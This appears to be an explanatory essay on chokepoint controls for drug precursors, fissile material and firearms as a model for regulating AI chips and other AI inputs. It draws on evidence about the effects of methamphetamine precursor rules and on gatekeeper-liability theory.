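# Precursor and chokepoint controls as a template for governing AI inputs

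## What chokepoint controls are

A chokepoint control is a legal rule that applies to the few firms or sites that most of a dangerous input must pass through. Governments have used such rules for decades to control nuclear material, guns and the chemicals used to make illicit drugs. Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted exports of the chips used to train large AI models, and some writers on AI policy want to go much further, using the older controls as a model.

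In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. Precursors are chemicals used to make illicit drugs, and they usually have lawful uses too. These two suppliers sold ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which go into cold and asthma medicines. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled for a time. The DEA did not have to find the laboratories or users. The drug had many makers and buyers, but its supply passed through a handful of companies that bought chemicals in bulk and resold them, so a rule applied to those companies could affect much of the trade at once.

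### Acting before the harm

A chokepoint control imposes duties on people who make, sell, ship or hold an input, before anyone has been harmed. A distributor who ships a large load of ephedrine without the required records breaks the law even if all of it ends up in cough medicine. Most criminal law, by contrast, applies after someone commits a forbidden act, when the police identify the offender and a court imposes a sentence that may discourage others.

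Chokepoint controls also place duties on suppliers rather than end users, who are numerous and have reason to hide. A chemical wholesaler or a gun shop has premises, accounts and a lawful business that its owner wants to keep. The law can make such a firm a gatekeeper that must refuse or report suspect customers. The firm then does part of the screening that the police would otherwise have to do, largely at its own expense. Sanctions can also be easier to impose. In 1993 Congress let the DEA deny or revoke a chemical distributor's registration without proof of criminal intent. The agency therefore doesn't have to prove what the seller knew, which a prosecutor often must do and which is usually the hard part of the case.

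A drawback of acting early is that most of the people a rule affects have done nothing wrong and never would. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that governments have often preferred to impose a fine, tax or other penalty after a harm has happened. They would reserve preventive controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. That reasoning fits nuclear weapons well, but methamphetamine less well, since no single batch is a catastrophe. The case for controlling methamphetamine early is that the police cannot catch enough of the makers one at a time. Proposals for AI mostly rely on the argument from catastrophe, so they must show that the catastrophe is a real prospect.

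### Three older regimes

The United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, concluded in Vienna in December 1988 and in force since November 1990, covers drug precursors. UN treaties of 1961 and 1971 already covered the drugs themselves. Under Article 12 of the 1988 convention, governments monitor international trade in the chemicals listed in its Table I and Table II. Chemical manufacturers, brokers, wholesalers and drug companies hold these chemicals lawfully. Also in 1988, the US Congress passed the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which requires firms to keep records of their sales of listed chemicals, report certain transactions and give notice of imports and exports. According to the DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, the act made the country the first major chemical producer with mandatory controls of this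 kind. It also let the DEA stop a shipment to a foreign company that it suspected of supplying traffickers. US law distinguishes precursors in the strict sense, which become part of the drug, from the solvents and catalysts that a laboratory also needs, and it lists both.

The nuclear regime controls fissile material, meaning plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Its lawful holders are governments and the operators they license, such as enrichment plants, fuel makers and reactors. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accepts safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that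 the member's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The member declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site. Much of the work consists of recording who produces the material, where it goes, and how its holders use and dispose of it. The treaty binds states, which must then bind their own plants, so the regime has one more layer than drug controls within a single country.

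National law governs firearms. The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in firearms to hold a federal licence. Licensed dealers must keep records of their sales and may not sell to several classes of people, including fugitives and people with felony convictions. Because tens of millions of people lawfully own guns, the act leaves most possession alone and concentrates on sales by dealers. A private owner who occasionally sells a gun needs no federal licence, so the control is much weaker after the first retail sale. Guns are also finished weapons, whereas ephedrine and enriched uranium are ingredients. The comparison is still useful because it shows how well a control works when it depends on tens of thousands of shops rather than two chemical suppliers.

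### How chips, data and algorithms become an AI system

Sastry and colleagues name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Skilled people are a fourth input, since they put the others together. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. For large systems, it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations large models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point.

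A large model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random. The algorithms, which are ordinary source code, define the shape of the formula and the procedure for adjusting the weights. To train a language model, roughly speaking, the chips take a passage from the data, calculate the model's prediction of the next word, compare it with the word that actually follows, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. This computation is a training run, and it produces a file of the learned weights. Developers usually then train the same weights further, for example to reward answers that human raters prefer, and that also counts as part of a training run.

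The weights file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips with suitable software, which then calculate the answer to a question piece by piece. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that running one copy of a finished model might need only a few dozen. (A company with millions of customers runs very many copies, which is why most AI compute already went to using models rather than training them when they wrote.) Anyone who obtains the weights can therefore skip data collection and training, and needs only the smaller set of chips.

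The size of a training run has a standard measure. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of the run. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, though the abbreviations in use for the two are confusingly alike. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second at a numerical precision common in training. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, partly because chips wait for data, and Sastry and colleagues assume that they reach 30 per cent of it. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, they use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On those figures the time for a single H100 would be

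2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 2,100 years. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a size that Amazon's cloud business had announced by then, would finish in about 39 days. At the rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour that the same calculation uses, the bill comes to roughly $100 million. So the customers for a run of this size are few, and the site that hosts it is a large industrial building with a power supply to match.

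Analysts measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, because a simple count would treat fast and slow chips alike. For example, 30,000 chips that are each a third as fast as an H100 equal 10,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of the connections between chips, which both affect how well a large group of chips can train a model.

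### Diversion and substitution

People evade a chokepoint control in two main ways. The first is diversion, which means moving a controlled item from lawful trade to a forbidden user or use. In March 1994, US customs inspectors at Dallas/Fort Worth airport seized 3.4 metric tons of commercially traded ephedrine on its way to a firm in Mexico that did not exist. The DEA later established that the shipment was part of more than 70 tons that Czech producers had made and three Swiss firms had brokered. An eligible buyer who purchases a pistol for someone barred from buying one also diverts a controlled item, on a smaller scale.

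Substitution means replacing a controlled input with an uncontrolled one, or with another source or method. The American law of 1988 covered ephedrine powder, but Congress had exempted over-the-counter tablets under strong pressure from the companies that sold them. Within a month of the law's enactment, agents found ephedrine tablets at an illegal methamphetamine laboratory for the first time. Thirty years later, the International Narcotics Control Board, which oversees the UN drug treaties, was still struggling with substitution. Its report for 2018 described "designer" precursors, chemicals that traffickers had commissioned or made to stay outside the controls.

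Better records and more inspections can catch diversion, because the item was once in the system and someone can notice that it is missing. They do little against substitution, because the replacement was never in the records. The regulator must then either add replacements to the controlled list, which somewhat burdens lawful trade, or accept that the control will miss them.

Diversion and substitution both have counterparts in AI. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that some people were already trying to get round the American export rules by smuggling chips, which is diversion. Others turned to substitutes, either chips below the legal limit or computing power rented from a cloud provider. Better algorithms are a slower form of substitution. Each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed quantity of uncontrolled chips becomes more useful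 over time. Nothing quite like this happened with uranium, because physics sets a minimum amount that a bomb needs.

### The proposal to treat chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, makes the boldest version of the comparison. It proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and it also invokes the precursors of chemical weapons. Sellers of high-end chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips are still there. These controls are aimed fairly narrowly at terrorist groups and small pariah states. Between great powers, the strategy relies on the threat of sabotage.

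Sastry and colleagues had drawn the same comparison a year earlier, with more reservations. The most serious was that nuclear history offers no obvious parallel to the public release of model weights. They also noted that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable model. In that respect, drug controls may be the closer precedent for AI, because a regulator of ephedrine, like a regulator of chips, oversees a large legal trade in which a suspicious order can look much like any other.

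The older regimes are worth copying only if the features that made them work are also present in AI. Judging that requires identifying those features and checking each AI input for them separately. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold, and few companies can make them. Model weights are a file, and a thief needs only one copy. A training run is an activity, which a regulator can observe only through the chips that carry it out or the people who order it.

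## Testing whether an input has a chokepoint

Before drafting any rule, a designer needs to find out whether the input has a chokepoint at all. Six questions do most of the work:

1. Can anyone cause the harm without the input?
2. How many suppliers does it have, and how quickly could a new one start?
3. Can an inspector find it and count it?
4. Can a supplier refuse a buyer?
5. Can the supplier tell a lawful buyer from an unlawful one?
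6. How long will the answers hold?

Sastry and colleagues base their case for controlling compute on its importance to leading models and on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. They rate AI chips well on all four. None of the four covers whether a supplier can tell lawful buyers from unlawful ones, which for drug precursors largely determines how much trouble a rule causes lawful buyers.

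### Applying the questions

Whether an input is necessary depends on the harm, so the designer of a control has to name the harm before asking what it requires. Developers of leading models clearly rely on compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the amount used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew about 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, and developers made up the difference by spending more, which suggests that they need the compute. But some specialised systems have shown impressive abilities with far less, so a rule on large chip purchases could reach every developer of general-purpose models and still miss someone who trains a small model for one dangerous task.

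When judging concentration, it is easier to count suppliers than to estimate how soon a new one could replace a supplier that the regulator has closed. If a chemical reseller needs little more than a warehouse and a telephone, closing the two largest may disrupt supply for only a few months. The machines that print the finest circuits on AI chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new manufacturer of those machines would need much longer to replace an existing one.

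An inspector has to find the input and measure it in a way that tracks the harm. Weight works for ephedrine and enriched uranium. Skilled people, who are also an input to AI, have no good measure. Citation counts favour older researchers and vary between fields, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a government may watch what scientists do. An inspector may also find an input without learning how it is used. A large data centre can cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, so officials can usually spot one in satellite images. They cannot tell from the outside which models its chips are training, or whether they are training any.

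A supplier's refusal to sell an input only works if the buyer can't copy it instead. Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for someone else. Chemicals and chips are both excludable and rivalrous, but a published algorithm is neither, since anyone can download it and share it without losing their own copy. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and Sastry and colleagues cite this as an example of how hard algorithms are to control.

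Telling lawful buyers from unlawful ones is hard because most buyers of a chemical or a chip are innocent. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that a seller's check flags 90 per cent of unlawful orders and 2 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, the check would flag 90 of the 100 unlawful ones and about 2,000 of the 99,900 lawful ones, so about 96 per cent of flagged orders would be lawful. A seller of equipment worth millions of dollars can afford to investigate each flagged order, but a pharmacist selling a box of cold tablets can't.

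Chokepoints can also disappear as technology changes. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes how American regulators dealt with harmful or infringing material online by putting pressure on the companies that carried, hosted or indexed it. Newer file-sharing programs then worked without a central website or service. The US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against the file-sharing company Grokster had no practical effect on the use of such software. Zittrain expected copyright owners and others with a grievance to turn next to the people who write the programs.

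The decay is likely to be more gradual for compute. Sastry and colleagues warn that any legal threshold for the size of a training run will have to change as algorithms and hardware improve, and they recommend that governments regularly review which technologies they control. It would also help if governments estimated how long a control will stay effective before they adopt it, because one that takes four years to set up and works for three is probably not worth the effort.

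### When a seller will refuse a customer

A scarce, easily counted input is still little use as a control point if its sellers keep serving suspect customers. The law professor Reinier Kraakman asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should hold such third parties responsible. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The wider debate he joined covered accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire immigrants without legal status.

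The theory begins with cases in which penalties on the wrongdoer don't work. Someone considering a crime for profit roughly compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose a batch of methamphetamine earns its maker $50,000 and the police catch one maker in fifty. A fine would have to exceed $50,000 ÷ 0.02, or $2.5 million, to deter him, and he almost certainly doesn't have that much. Prison can punish someone who can't pay a fine, but it is expensive for the state, and so is hiring enough police to catch many more makers. A chemical wholesaler, by contrast, has assets, an address and a business to lose.

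In Zittrain's summary, Kraakman set four conditions for making a third party act as a gatekeeper:

- The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state could realistically impose on the wrongdoers would deter it.
- Private firms have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other sellers they could try.
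- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, including the friction that gatekeeping duties create between a firm and its ordinary customers.

Concentration matters most in limiting buyers' ability to try other sellers. Looking back on his theory, Kraakman (1998) wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid honest gatekeepers. If each seller independently has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that a market contains at least one dishonest seller is about 10 per cent with two sellers and 92 per cent with 50. Criminals still have to find a dishonest seller, but they have a strong incentive to look and can tell each other which sellers are dishonest.

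Gatekeepers can also do different jobs. In Kraakman's terms, whistleblowers report suspicions to the authorities, bouncers turn customers away on simple grounds, and chaperones know a client well enough to monitor and influence its conduct over time. An auditor may be able to act as a chaperone, but a shop assistant who sees a customer for two minutes can hardly be more than a bouncer. A rule that requires finer judgement at the counter will probably work poorly.

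The condition that a gatekeeper will act is most likely to fail when the gatekeeper profits from the forbidden sale. In October 2010 CVS, the largest operator of retail pharmacies in the United States, admitted unlawfully selling pseudoephedrine to criminals who made methamphetamine. It agreed to pay $75 million in civil penalties and forfeit $2.6 million in profits, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California in *CVS Admits Illegally Selling Pseudoephedrine to Criminals Who Made Methamphetamine* (2010). The sales took place in California and Nevada in 2007 and 2008, the Los Angeles Times reported in *CVS will pay record fine over sale of drug* (2010), and prosecutors blamed them for a surge in methamphetamine production in California. Federal law already capped how much pseudoephedrine one person could buy in a month, and CVS had both the duty and the means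 to refuse the sales.

The penalty was about 29 times the profit, but a seller facing the same figures could still expect to gain if detection were unlikely enough. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected gain is $2.6 million − *p* × $77.6 million, which is positive whenever *p* is below about 3.4 per cent, or one in 30. This calculation leaves out damage to reputation and doesn't show what anyone at CVS thought. It does show that a regulator who makes a seller responsible still has to inspect that seller. This is easier than chasing the drug makers because the seller is easy to find, and in this case the seller could also pay $77.6 million.

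Professional standing doesn't guarantee that a gatekeeper will stop misconduct either. *Gatekeepers* (2006), a later book that shares its main title with Kraakman's article, examines why auditors, lawyers, securities analysts and credit-rating agencies failed to prevent the disasters at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Auditors have an obvious conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. A chip seller has a similar conflict when a customer wants to place a large and slightly odd order.

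*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, argues that lawmakers can justify gatekeeper liability only if adding it to the liability of individuals and companies deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. That depends on many conditions that lawmakers cannot easily establish. Direct enforcement against companies at least has a known defendant with money. The drug trade often has no such defendant, so gatekeeper liability is easier to justify there. Anyone proposing such a control should still compare it with the alternatives, using estimates of what it prevents and what it costs.

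### Estimating how much harm a control prevents

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

harm prevented = share passing the point × share refused or caught × share not replaced

The share passing the point is the fraction of wrongdoers' supply that goes through the firms the rule covers. Sellers refuse some of that supply, and inspectors catch more of it. The last factor is the fraction of the lost supply that wrongdoers do not replace through another seller, country or method.

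In an invented example, 80 per cent of the supply passes the point, the control stops half of it, and wrongdoers fail to replace 40 per cent of what they lose. The control then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 per cent, of the harm, which is much lower than any of the three figures. The table shows the effect of raising each factor to 100 per cent while holding the other two constant.

| Change | Calculation | Harm prevented |
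|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 16% |
| All supply passes the point | 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
| The control stops everything that passes | 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 | 32% |
| Wrongdoers can replace nothing | 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 | 40% |

The smallest factor has the most room for improvement, and in this example it is the share not replaced. A regulator with money to spend would therefore do better to close off substitutes than to bring the last few distributors under the rule. Regulators may well be tempted to do the opposite, because inspectors can count distributors and refusals but don't see replacement.

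The three factors also affect each other. If sellers refuse more orders, wrongdoers have more reason to look for substitutes. Suppose stricter checks raise the share refused or caught from 0.5 to 0.8, but the share not replaced falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If the other factor stays at 0.8, the product is still 16 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25). The regulator would report far more refusals but would have prevented no more harm. Controls can also lose their effect over time as wrongdoers find substitutes. When the DEA closed the two large precursor suppliers in 1995, the price of methamphetamine tripled, but only temporarily, which suggests that the makers found other sources.

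The formula also assumes that harm is proportional to supply. This is reasonable for a street drug, and preventing 16 per cent of the harm may be well worthwhile. But a single nuclear bomb or engineered epidemic is a disaster, so for such harms it makes more sense to read the result as the chance of stopping one attempt. If five groups try independently and the control has a 16 per cent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all five is about one in 10,000. Raising the figure to 90 per cent per attempt still gives only a 59 per cent chance of stopping all five. People who justify a control as a way to prevent catastrophe therefore need it to stop nearly every attempt, or need another defence behind it.

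### Why enforcement is cheap, and who pays the rest

The cost has two parts:

cost = firms supervised × cost per firm + lawful transactions × burden on each

Enforcement at a chokepoint is cheap because the number of firms is small. Suppose that supervising a chemical wholesaler costs $50,000 a year, including inspectors' time and the firm's own record-keeping. A hundred wholesalers would then cost $5 million. If the police had to find 5,000 illegal laboratories instead, at $20,000 each, they would spend $100 million, and new laboratories would keep opening. (These figures are also invented.)

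Controls also burden lawful buyers, who wait, fill in forms, travel further or go without. This burden doesn't appear in any agency's budget. It may be tiny for each buyer, but there can be tens of millions of them.

Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (*Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, 2015) tried to put a price on this burden for pseudoephedrine, which is both a decongestant and a precursor. In November 2014 they asked 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to imagine wanting a cold medicine. Each participant worked through ten sets of four options: two pseudoephedrine products with different restrictions, an unrestricted product containing phenylephrine, and buying nothing. Phenylephrine is an alternative decongestant, though there is little evidence that it works better than a placebo when swallowed.

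The researchers varied the prices at random to see how much cheaper a product had to be before people would accept a restriction. They preferred this to asking people what each restriction was worth, because people tend to answer with the value of the whole product instead. Their statistical model, a conditional logit, estimates how each feature of a product changes the probability that someone chooses it. They could then put a dollar value on a restriction by comparing its effect with that of a one-dollar price increase. They weighted the answers so that the sample matched the US population by sex, race, education, income and several other characteristics.

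They estimated that people would want $9.68 a box in compensation for having to ask for the product at the counter (95 per cent confidence interval $7.03 to $12.33), and $14.17 for needing a prescription ($9.76 to $18.58). They applied these values to an estimated 57 million boxes sold for legitimate use in 2010, and put the yearly burden of nationwide rules at about $550 million for behind-the-counter sales and $810 million for a prescription requirement.

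These numbers are worth treating with caution because the choices were hypothetical, and people may pay less attention to prices when they aren't spending their own money. Some of the results are also odd. Having to show identification made no significant difference, and respondents apparently valued purchase limits, at $3.85 a box. In a model of this type, a positive coefficient normally means that people choose products with that feature more often. The published coefficients for the counter and prescription rules are positive, while those for price and purchase limits are negative. On the usual reading, respondents liked prescription requirements and disliked purchase limits, but Finlay and colleagues interpret the signs the other way round.

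The argument about hidden costs holds even if the estimate is far too high. At $1 a box, about a tenth of the lower figure, the burden would still be $57 million a year, more than ten times the invented cost of supervising a hundred wholesalers. As Finlay and colleagues point out, the rules provide no way to distinguish a buyer with a cold from a buyer who makes methamphetamine, so both bear the burden.

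Designers should start with a control as far up the supply chain as they can while still catching the diversion, because the number of sales covered and the burden on ordinary buyers usually grow further down. A rule for wholesalers covers a limited number of bulk orders, and people buying cold medicine never notice it. A rule at the pharmacy counter covers every box, but it may still be worth having because people can make methamphetamine in small batches from medicines bought in shops, and a wholesale rule would miss them.

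### Few suppliers are also few lobbyists

One drawback of concentration is that a handful of large suppliers can agree on what they want, and pay for lobbying, far more easily than thousands of small shops can. The makers of cold tablets lobbied successfully for an exemption from the American precursor law of 1988. Large firms may also welcome a rule that is too strict, because an expensive licence protects those that already have one from new competitors. Sastry and colleagues report that critics of AI licensing fear it would create barriers to competition, centralise power and let the industry capture its regulator.

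Gatekeeping also gives firms power over other people. The article *The New Gatekeepers* describes American rules that require large firms to reserve the right to inspect the third parties they deal with, and to pressure or punish violators. This helps regulators who are short of money, but if poorly designed, it creates a large area of unaccountable authority. Customers can usually appeal a government agency's refusal, but they may have no one to complain to and nowhere else to buy if a dominant supplier turns them down.

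One reasonable reply to the worry about lobbying is that small firms lobby too, through trade associations, and that a market with thousands of sellers is harder to inspect and easier for wrongdoers to get round. With only a few firms, a regulator can examine each one closely and publish its decisions, and outsiders can follow the regulator's work. CVS received what was then the largest civil penalty under the Controlled Substances Act despite its size, although that is only one case. Some of the safeguards that Sastry and colleagues propose for compute would also help, such as excluding small-scale users from the rules and giving procedural protections to those the rules affect.

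The reply is weaker when the few suppliers sit in one country. That country's government can then tighten or relax the control for trade or diplomatic reasons unrelated to the harm. Other governments cannot run the control without its consent, and they may not trust it to be fair. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, in which the excluded countries build their own supply chains, as a risk of controlling compute. Each refusal to supply those countries gives them another reason to pay for a rival source, even an inefficient one. A designer who relies on a single country's suppliers should therefore assume the control will not last as long, and try to bring the governments of likely rival suppliers into it early.

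## Listing precursor chemicals and measuring the effect

Companies in many countries make and trade drug precursors, so a trafficker refused by suppliers in one country can order from those in another. The 1988 convention tries to prevent this by giving its members a common list of chemicals and a way to warn each other about shipments. Researchers have since measured drug prices, purity and use after more than 30 precursor rules and police actions. The results range from a halving of hospital admissions to no detectable change, and much of the difference seems to come from which suppliers the rule covered.

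### From the list to the shipment

The convention sorts chemicals into two tables. Table I is mostly precursors that become part of the drug, plus a few other chemicals that drug makers find hard to replace. Table II is mostly solvents and acids, which have very large legal markets. The convention requires advance notice of exports only for Table I chemicals, and only when the importing country has asked for it.

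For a chemical in Table I, the control works roughly like this:

1. Governments license or register the firms that make and distribute the chemical, or supervise them in some other way.
2. The firms label shipments correctly, name the exporter, the importer and the quantity in their commercial documents, and keep those documents for at least two years.
3. They report suspicious orders to the authorities.
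4. Before an export, officials in the exporting country tell the importing country who is sending the chemical, who will receive it, how much there is, and when and where it should arrive.
5. Officials in the importing country check the buyer and can object, and the exporting country can then stop the shipment.

The final check requires little investigation. Officials find out whether the buyer exists, whether it is allowed to handle the chemical, and whether a company of its size could use the amount ordered. They should immediately reject an order from a non-existent firm, such as the order for the ephedrine that customs inspectors seized in Dallas in 1994. A front company with a real licence and a believable order is much harder to catch.

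The American act of 1988 imposes similar duties. Importers and exporters must give at least 15 days' notice of any shipment above a set size and report any losses (Giommoni, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, 2024). Officials can also disqualify customers. In August 2000 the DEA suspended two shipments from a company in Karachi to one in San Antonio (DEA, *Mediplas Innovations; Suspension of Shipments*, 2002). The shipments contained 518.5 kilograms of ephedrine and 798.55 kilograms of pseudoephedrine. The two orders held up 1.3 tons of precursors. Without them, the police could have intercepted the chemicals only in small lots, after they had spread among many buyers.

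Governments have sent about 500,000 of the international notices through PEN Online, a system the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) has run since 2006. It covered nearly 28,000 shipments in 2024. UN News (2026) reported that more than 190 countries and territories used it to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. That averages about 180 per country or territory, which an office of a few people could check.

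Not every government checks. The INCB reports that recipients have viewed 85 per cent of notices, so officials in the importing countries never opened about 75,000 of them. They can't object to a shipment if they haven't read the notice, although the record may still help a later investigation.

The system's best recent success came in March 2025, when governments used it to prevent the diversion of three tons of a precursor for fentanyl, the synthetic opioid that causes most American overdose deaths. The INCB estimated that the shipment could have yielded 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. In announcing the case, the United Nations noted that the chemical had come under the convention's controls only in December 2024. A few months earlier, the convention would not have required the exporting country to tell anyone about the order.

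### The lag before a listing

A chemical gets onto the list only after traffickers have used it enough for someone to notice. Police seize something unfamiliar, a laboratory identifies it, and a government or the INCB proposes it for control. Governments then comment, and the INCB assesses how much the chemical contributes to illicit manufacture, how much lawful industry needs it, and how easily each could switch to a substitute. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes, with a two-thirds majority required for listing. The listing takes full effect 180 days after the UN notifies member states, which must also write it into their own law.

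The last stage alone therefore takes about half a year, and a trafficker can place a different order much faster. After governments put the two main fentanyl precursors under international control, suppliers began making and shipping alternatives, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide array of substitute precursors as one reason synthetic drugs are harder to control than plant-based drugs.

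A rough calculation shows how much the lag matters. Suppose that each new substitute circulates for *L* months before its listing takes effect, and that the listing then disrupts production for *S* months until drug makers adopt the next one. The control disrupts production for this share of the time:

*S* ÷ (*L* + *S*)

If *L* is 24 months and *S* is 6, the share is 6 ÷ 30, or 20 per cent. Halving the lag (6 ÷ 18) or doubling the time it takes to find the next substitute (12 ÷ 36) raises it to 33 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each disruption is complete, which is rarely true.

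The INCB has tried to shorten the lag and cover the period before a listing. In 2024, the commission listed two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs on the INCB's recommendation (INCB, 2025). Since 2022, a second online system, PEN Online Light, has let governments exchange notices about chemicals that are not on the international list. The INCB also gives governments a list of possible substitutes for controlled chemicals, so that governments can watch for these substitutes in advance. Both tools are voluntary, so they work best between governments that already want to cooperate.

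Traffickers commission designer precursors to stay outside the controls. Many of these chemicals have no lawful use, so there is no legitimate trade in which a suspicious order would stand out. But this also means a government can ban a whole family of them, including some that no trafficker has tried yet, without disrupting lawful trade. It can't do the same with ordinary solvents, because they have lawful uses.

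### What happened after the 1995 shutdown

The closure of two large American suppliers in May 1995 gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to measure the effect of a precursor control. Most enforcement changes gradually, and its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes. The closures removed a large part of the supply almost at once, for a reason that had little to do with demand for the drug at the time.

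Dobkin and Nicosia tracked methamphetamine prices, purity, hospital admissions, arrests and other measures before and after the shutdown, mainly in California. Hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine didn't change. They should have fallen too if a shift in hospital practice or policing had caused the fall in methamphetamine cases.

| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
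| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Down 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
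| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Down 55% | No separate recovery time reported |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | – |

Price recovered in four months, much sooner than purity, so price alone would understate how long the disruption lasted. A buyer who pays the old price for a gram that is half as pure pays twice as much for the drug itself. Hospital admissions followed purity more closely than price, which makes sense if people were getting less methamphetamine for their money.

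Reports from the time support the finding of a shortage. Recorded episodes involving methamphetamine rose by 261 per cent between 1991 and 1994 and rose again in the first half of 1995, then fell in the second half. Santa Cruz County (1998) also cited local epidemiologists who reported shortages in San Diego, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco in late 1995.

Dobkin and Nicosia's evidence suggests that the shutdown reduced drug use but not crimes such as burglary. The result for crime is more surprising, because people often assume that users steal to pay for drugs and will steal less if they use less. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* quotes a newspaper reporter's claim that crime and addiction fell together in 1995–96, as the price rose, but Dobkin and Nicosia's evidence supports only the part about drug use. Perhaps the users who commit most of the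 thefts are also the last to give up, or perhaps those who kept buying needed more money to do so.

It is very hard to separate the effect of the closures from that of a federal law extending controls to ephedrine tablets, which took effect only three months later, in August 1995. Other researchers have credited that law with a 48 per cent fall in Californian hospital admissions and a drop of about 68 percentage points in purity. Those figures are so close to Dobkin and Nicosia's that both sets of studies are probably measuring largely the same fall. The new law may have prolonged a shortage that the closures started.

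### Limits on pharmacy sales

Congress extended federal precursor controls to over-the-counter medicines in stages. A 1993 act extended the 1988 controls to tablets whose only active ingredient was ephedrine. A 1996 act covered larger sales of combination medicines but exempted blister packs, the foil-backed sheets in which most cold tablets are sold. In 2000 Congress lowered the sales threshold but kept the exemption. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, write that each of these laws led methamphetamine makers to switch to whatever source was still unregulated. By the early 2000s many American methamphetamine laboratories were buying ordinary cold medicine.

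Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states responded with limits on retail sales. The laws capped how much each customer could buy and required shops to keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required buyers to show identification, and 24 states made shops keep a log of buyers to stop people from evading the cap through repeat visits.

Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change over the same months in places that hadn't. If discoveries of laboratories fell from 100 to 50 a month in states with the law and from 100 to 80 in states without it, other causes would presumably account for 20 of the 50 fewer discoveries, leaving 30 to attribute to the law. The actual model also allows for permanent differences between states and a separate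 trend in each.

State laws that took effect at different times provide better evidence than a single national before-and-after comparison, because an unrelated event would have to follow the same timetable to mislead the researchers. They counted laboratories using a national police database and took prices and purity from STRIDE, the DEA's records of drugs bought by its agents and others. They measured drug use with workplace and hospital drug tests because surveys were too imprecise to show monthly changes.

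They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. Domestic production fell by only about 25 per cent, because most of the laboratories that disappeared were small. They found no evidence that the quality-adjusted price rose, and no significant change in drug use or in the relevant arrests. Users apparently got methamphetamine elsewhere, and the DEA reported that imports from Mexico grew at around the same time.

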